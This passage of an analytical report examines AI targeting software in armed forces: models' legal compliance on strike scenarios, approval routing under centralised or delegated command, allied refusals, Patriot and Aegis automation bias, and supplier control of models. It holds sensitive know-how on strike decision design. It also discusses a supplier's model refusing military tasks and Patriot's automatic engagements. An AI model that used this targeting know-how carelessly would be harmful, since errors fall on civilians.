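| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse in cities than in open country, and mountains and forests caused similar trouble. A test in the desert would therefore be weak evidence of how a model performs in a city. The worst results came from small models that run without a network connection, which would be attractive where the enemy jams radio links. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it run faster, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

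In the study, the three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. The scenarios named no countries, so the models apparently recognised the conflict from other details. A military staff could therefore find that its planning software refuses requests about one region but not another, for reasons unrelated to the legality of the plan. The study does not break down legal compliance by region, so it can't show whether that differed too.

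The compliance figures should also be read with some caution, because three of the tested models, including the top scorer, acted as judges. The judges applied checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using such checklists agreed with human experts about 89 per cent of the time.

A model can apply the law and still fail to account for local facts, as in one scenario that resembles the 2008 battle for Chad's capital, N'Djamena. Rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital, and dust covers the emblems on the hospital's roof. DeepSeek-V3.2 ruled out tank fire at the building in case it collapsed onto the hospital. But it also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, and Li and colleagues point out that vehicles in the courtyard could explode beside the patients.

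### What a regional version needs before use

A staff should test a regional version on cases from that region, especially on the civilian objects that look most like local targets. People who know the area should establish the right answers, and the staff should report errors separately for each community. If testers find no mistakes in 60 cases, the true error rate could still be about 5 per cent. They would need about 300 cases without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. The staff should repeat the test after the season changes or many people flee.

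After strikes, the force has to compare expected harm with actual harm, but US forces have lost much of their capacity to do this. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 staff to nine that year and scrapped a database of harm to civilians. It was also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The assistant can't replace those records, because it would need them to learn from. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the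 Pentagon might partly restore the programme.

The legal minimum should be stored outside the files that regional staff can edit. Staff could add a shrine to the protected list on their own, but should need agreement from outside the region to remove one. Before release, testers should run the name-and-nationality test on enough cases to detect a small difference.

Finally, everyone who uses the software should be able to see what differs from the standard version. For the farmland in the sensor example, with invented entries, the list might look like this:

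| Setting | Standard | This region | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms from other vehicles | 20% | 40% | Local test in March |
| Suspicious vehicles that are launchers | 50% | 10% | Patrol reports, adjusted for number of searches |
| Population near the target | Recent survey | Census from 1997 | No newer data; analyst must check |
| Value of one expected civilian death | 1 | 1 | Locked |

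The software should also run each case with the standard settings and tell the commander if the recommendation changes. The flagged vehicle has an 82 per cent chance of being a launcher with the standard settings and a 20 per cent chance with the local ones. Before anyone launches a weapon, a commander who sees both figures can ask the analyst how good the March test was.

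## Should the model and its interface differ by command structure?

The commander who asks about the March test may not have the authority to approve the strike. Armed forces differ in which level of command holds that authority, and they may move it up or down during a war, so the software has to send each request to the right person.

Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, explain that a British Targeting and Effects Directive defines the targets in an operation and who may take which decisions. Ministers and senior officials keep the decisions on very sensitive targets. Commanders can take many of the others, depending largely on the type of target and the expected harm to civilians. An invented set of orders might look like this:

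| Target | Under 1 expected civilian death | 1 to 5 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | Brigade | Division | Theatre headquarters |
| Bridge or power station | Division | Theatre headquarters | Minister |
| Site on the restricted list | Theatre headquarters | Minister | Minister |

Like the casualty cut-off, these orders determine only who decides. They also give the brigade a reason to estimate low, because it keeps the decision if it estimates 0.9 deaths but loses it at 1.1. Auditors should look for estimates that cluster just below a limit.

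Forces sometimes change such orders during a campaign. In the war against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command originally decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike. In 2016 the coalition passed that decision to the task-force commander or a deputy (*Changing the Rules of Engagement*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

### One request, two routes

Suppose a brigade finds the launcher beside the clinic at 14:00. The second officer, whose troops are under rocket fire, commands the brigade, and the first officer commands the theatre headquarters. The smaller weapon is out of range. The table shows how the request moves through a force that holds approval at theatre level and through one that has delegated it to the brigade. The times are invented.

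| Step completed | Centralised | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst confirms the launcher | 14:04 | 14:04 |
| Operations analyst prepares the options | 14:07 | 14:07 |
| Division reviews the request | 14:12 | No review |
| Legal adviser comments | 14:20 | 14:09, by radio |
| Commander decides | 14:22 | 14:10 |
| Operator could activate the weapon | 14:25 | 14:11 |

More people check the request on the centralised route, but the information they check is older. By the time the operator could launch, the analyst's confirmation is 21 minutes old, compared with 7 minutes on the delegated route, so an ambulance has three times as long to arrive unnoticed.

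The two routes also lead to opposite decisions, because the brigade commander's weights favour striking now and the theatre commander's favour waiting. Moving the authority down a level reverses the recommendation even though the facts and rules stay the same, which is another reason for headquarters to set a range for the weights.

In a centralised command structure, the brigade must not send up only its preferred option. Under US doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), planners already receive the reasoning of whoever nominated a target. The software should add the rejected options and rescore every option using the weights of the officer who will decide.

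Most of the other changes concern approvals, alerts and time limits:

| | Centralised headquarters | Unit with delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Brigade can only forward a request | Brigade can approve within its written limits |
| Alerts | Tell the brigade when evidence expires in the queue | Tell theatre headquarters about each strike and the running total of expected harm |
| Time limit | Approval lapses without a fresh look at the target | The delegation itself expires, for example at 18:00 |
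| Lost radio link | No answer means no approval | Brigade continues within its limits and sends its log later |

If a new report raises the expected harm above the brigade's limit, the request should go up to division.

Centralised approval breaks down when there are too many targets. A theatre commander who spent five minutes on each of 300 requests would need 25 hours. Tollast and colleagues expect that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. British ministers have become used to close involvement in sensitive operations. One defence official told the researchers that social media shows the damage instantly and brings demands for ministers to account for it. This may make ministers less willing to delegate when the number of strikes requires it.

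Delegating by expected harm alone would miss the risk that a small unit strikes an enemy headquarters far behind the front, which could disrupt the wider campaign or provoke a larger response. Small units increasingly have weapons with that range. The orders should therefore also limit how far units can strike, much as Deveraux would keep the longest-range weapons under senior control.

### When two allies get different answers

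A coalition commander can't necessarily order every unit to attack. Countries lend their forces with national restrictions, and a representative called a red card holder can refuse a target on a country's behalf. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, explains that the holder's team considers whether it is allowed to strike, whether it wants to, and whether it has the means. The software must therefore accept a refusal even if the strike would break no rule.

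Allies also have different legal duties. Most European members of NATO have ratified Additional Protocol I, but the United States has not. The US military regards some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, such as oil the enemy sells to pay for the fighting. Many allies disagree, so a single legality score can't represent both positions.

Allies can disagree even about shared doctrine. Belgium recorded a reservation in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, because a diagram seemed to show the law of armed conflict ceasing to apply too early, at the point where self-defence begins. A Belgian crew would presumably not accept a "self-defence" button that skipped the proportionality check. Allies may also start from different estimates of harm, since France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (*CJCSI 3160.01B*, 2015) have each issued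 their own method.

Suppose the smaller weapon is available for the launcher beside the clinic. Country A owns the aircraft that would drop it, and country B owns the drone that is watching the launcher. Both countries expect the strike to kill one civilian. A's rules let its commander approve a strike expected to kill up to three civilians, so A's software permits it. B's rules forbid any part in a strike within 200 metres of a medical site, so B's software blocks it.

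B should decide whether its drone, drone crew and video can be used, and nobody in A's forces should be able to override a refusal. A should decide the same for its own aircraft. If B refuses, A can still consider attacking, but only on its remaining evidence.

With the first officer's weights, the smaller weapon scored 0.22 and waiting scored 0.30. Suppose that losing B's video raises the strike's score for lack of verification from 0.3 to 0.8:

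0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Waiting still scores 0.30 because A's own drone would arrive in the meantime. A's software now recommends waiting too. B has not overruled A, but A would have missed the change if its software had kept using the old figure.

A's response should also depend on why B refused. If B refused because its analysts had just seen patients arrive, A must check that before attacking, since A has its own duty to verify the target. If B's lawyers think the strike is unlawful, A's legal adviser should answer them before the attack. If B is only following national policy, A need not follow the same policy. B should therefore label its refusal as a matter of fact, law or policy. B may want to keep the details of its policy secret, but it should never withhold a fact about civilians.

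A simpler rule would apply the strictest ally's answer to everyone. That may suit a jointly owned weapon, but in a large coalition one country's buffer zone could leave another country's troops under fire. The opposite danger is that a coalition passes each refused target to the member with the loosest rules. The country that receives the target should at least see the earlier refusal. Tollast and colleagues warn that if allied systems are not connected, one may mark a site as legitimate even though another has flagged it as a risk to civilians.

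### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show how differently organisations can use similar software. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input while a person stands by to stop them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services governed them.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
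|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Training and doctrine preferred human decisions |
| Crew role | Confirm or halt what the system proposed | Several qualified sailors identified each contact |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little judgement | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment could fail |
| Accident | Shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 |

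Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site, an error that had little to do with how crews used Patriot. In the other two, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three airmen died. In its review, the Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

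Putting a person in charge of firing did not prevent mistakes. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a crew member confirmed the wrong target. Breaking Defense notes that Patriot shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced new measures to put people firmly in control. Patriot shot down the two aircraft in a total of only 11 launches.

The Navy's approach failed in a different way when the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, already fighting Iranian ships, reported that the airliner was a descending military aircraft. Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. A preference for human decisions can still lead crews to fire. In its 1991 manual, written after that disaster, the Navy told crews that if time was short and a contact did not identify itself correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

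The comparison is good evidence that a default setting, a training course and the number of people who identify a contact can change what "human control" means in practice. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because the systems differed, the crews worked on land and at sea in different wars, and the study compares a few famous accidents without counting the engagements that went well. Copying the Navy's staffing might therefore improve another force's decisions, or it might only put more people under stress.

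### Britain's responsible officers and targeting plans

Each component organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer in response to the ministry's 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). These officers oversee how their organisation adopts AI but do not approve attacks. Whoever runs the organisation's AI training must consult them.

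The directive requires meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under it, the ministry judges a system by how it works rather than what it does, so it keeps no list of acceptable systems. By that standard, the same targeting software could comply in one headquarters but not in another where nobody has time to check its output. The responsible officer would be a sensible choice to review any change in who can press "approve". But the ministry admits that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished when it was published.

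Those tools will soon govern more, because Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* reported in November 2026 that the government had pledged more than £1 billion, with a first version due in 2026 and delivery in 2027. In an example from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a ship detects drones approaching an island base, and some get past it. The data passes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

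Other plans give people a smaller role. Tollast and colleagues quote one of the programme's principles as "automation by default, human by exception". Another is that legal and ethical checks must speed up operations, not slow them. The researchers object that any extra check takes time. This is true of checks that need judgement, but software can route a request faster than a staff officer can by telephone.

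In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence asks for policy written as computer code, with audit trails that nobody can alter. Code would work well for the orders on who may approve a launcher strike with 0.8 expected deaths, but not for deciding whether those deaths are excessive. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) note in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI, which makes it more urgent to settle which rules belong in code.

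### A commander and a political officer

A single "approve" button would not fit the command structure of China's People's Liberation Army. From regiment level upwards, a military commander and a political commissar share the leadership of a unit under its Communist Party committee. The committee decides major questions collectively, and the commander then carries out the military decisions. In an emergency, a leader can act first and report to the committee afterwards. Little public evidence shows how Chinese forces would apply these general rules of command to autonomous weapons.

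If they applied them directly, the committee would probably set the weights, the limits on the weapon and the extent of any delegation. The software would have to record that joint decision and stop either officer from changing it alone. If a launcher were about to fire, one officer could approve the attack, and the software would then set a deadline for the report.

Approval by both a commander and a commissar would not necessarily provide two independent checks, because the commissar is mainly responsible for Party control, discipline and morale, and may be looking at the same screen as the commander.

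### Keeping control when the model changes

A force can lose some control to the company that supplies its model, even if it organises its approvals carefully. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on Claude. A supplier can make a model refuse certain tasks, change it in an update or withdraw it. Staff may also gradually adjust their expectations to what the model will do.

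Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six things:

- what kinds of output may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer gets each task
- when to change or restore a version
- the limits on use and the triggers for senior review
- the logs
- final approval

In one proposed design, the supplier's model produces analysis in a standard format. State-owned software checks the analysis against its rules and sends difficult cases to more senior people. Staff can see which model version, data and rules shaped the output, and can reject it without disrupting the work. Only an authorised person or institution can turn it into an operational decision. Replacing the model would not change the brigade's limits and approvals.

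However, even in a standard format, the same confidence score can reflect different accuracy in different models. Suppose a force lets one analyst check any label with a confidence above 0.85 and requires two analysts for the rest. If it switches to a new model, the share of labels above 0.85 that are wrong might rise from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100. Those labels would still get only one check, and the screen would look the same. The force should run the new model on its own test cases before switching, and keep the old one ready. Wei and Shu call for the power to restore old versions.

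Their design also fits a headquarters better than an autonomous weapon, because they rule out letting a model's output trigger an attack directly. A loitering munition does roughly that when it recognises a launcher and attacks it. Their rule could allow such a weapon only if activating it counted as the final approval.

A more basic objection to state control is that a government that controls every limit can also loosen any of them, including those a supplier had insisted on. But a company's refusal is an unreliable safeguard for civilians, because the state can change supplier, and the refusal may also leave troops without a tool they need under fire. It would be better for the state to control the minimum limits required by law and prevent the units that use the software from changing them.

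Wei and Shu offer an argument but no experiment, and they withhold the inner workings of the system they are promoting, so nobody can check whether it would do what they describe. Their most useful suggestion is that allies could share formats for evidence, restrictions, logs and approvals while using different models. One country could then send another a refusal and the reason for it. Britain has a particular interest in this because, as Tinline (2026) argues in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, the United States offers the most advanced defence technology, but relying on it reduces sovereignty.

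### Fitted or common software?

Software fitted to each command structure shows people only the decisions they can make. It also doesn't make a brigade that has lost its radio link wait for an approval its orders don't require. But using the same software everywhere makes it easier for officers to move between units, for allies to work together and for investigators to compare logs.

Fitting the whole system to each unit's command structure is dangerous when officers transfer. If "approve" launches an attack in one brigade and forwards a request in another, an officer who changes brigades may eventually press it by mistake. Aviation offers some guidance, because Airbus and Boeing differ on how far automation should limit a pilot. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if designers apply it consistently and explain it clearly, and that they should warn existing users of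 any departure from it.

One danger of common software is that a minister who can open the same live picture as the brigade may start making decisions that the orders have delegated. The log would still list the brigade commander as the person who approved the strike.

The best compromise is probably to keep the evidence, scores, button names and log format the same everywhere, and put the approval rules in a separate file that the next higher headquarters controls. Every screen should show the rule in force, for example "Brigade may approve launcher strikes under 1 expected death until 18:00". Before using a new rules file, staff should send test requests just above and just below each limit to see where they go.

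No published trial appears to have compared software fitted to each command structure with software common to all of them. Britain could run one with the Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI wants the forces to test at realistic scale. Teams could handle the same requests under centralised and delegated approval, and then half the officers could swap teams. It would be worth counting how many officers press the wrong button after the swap, before the system is used in war.
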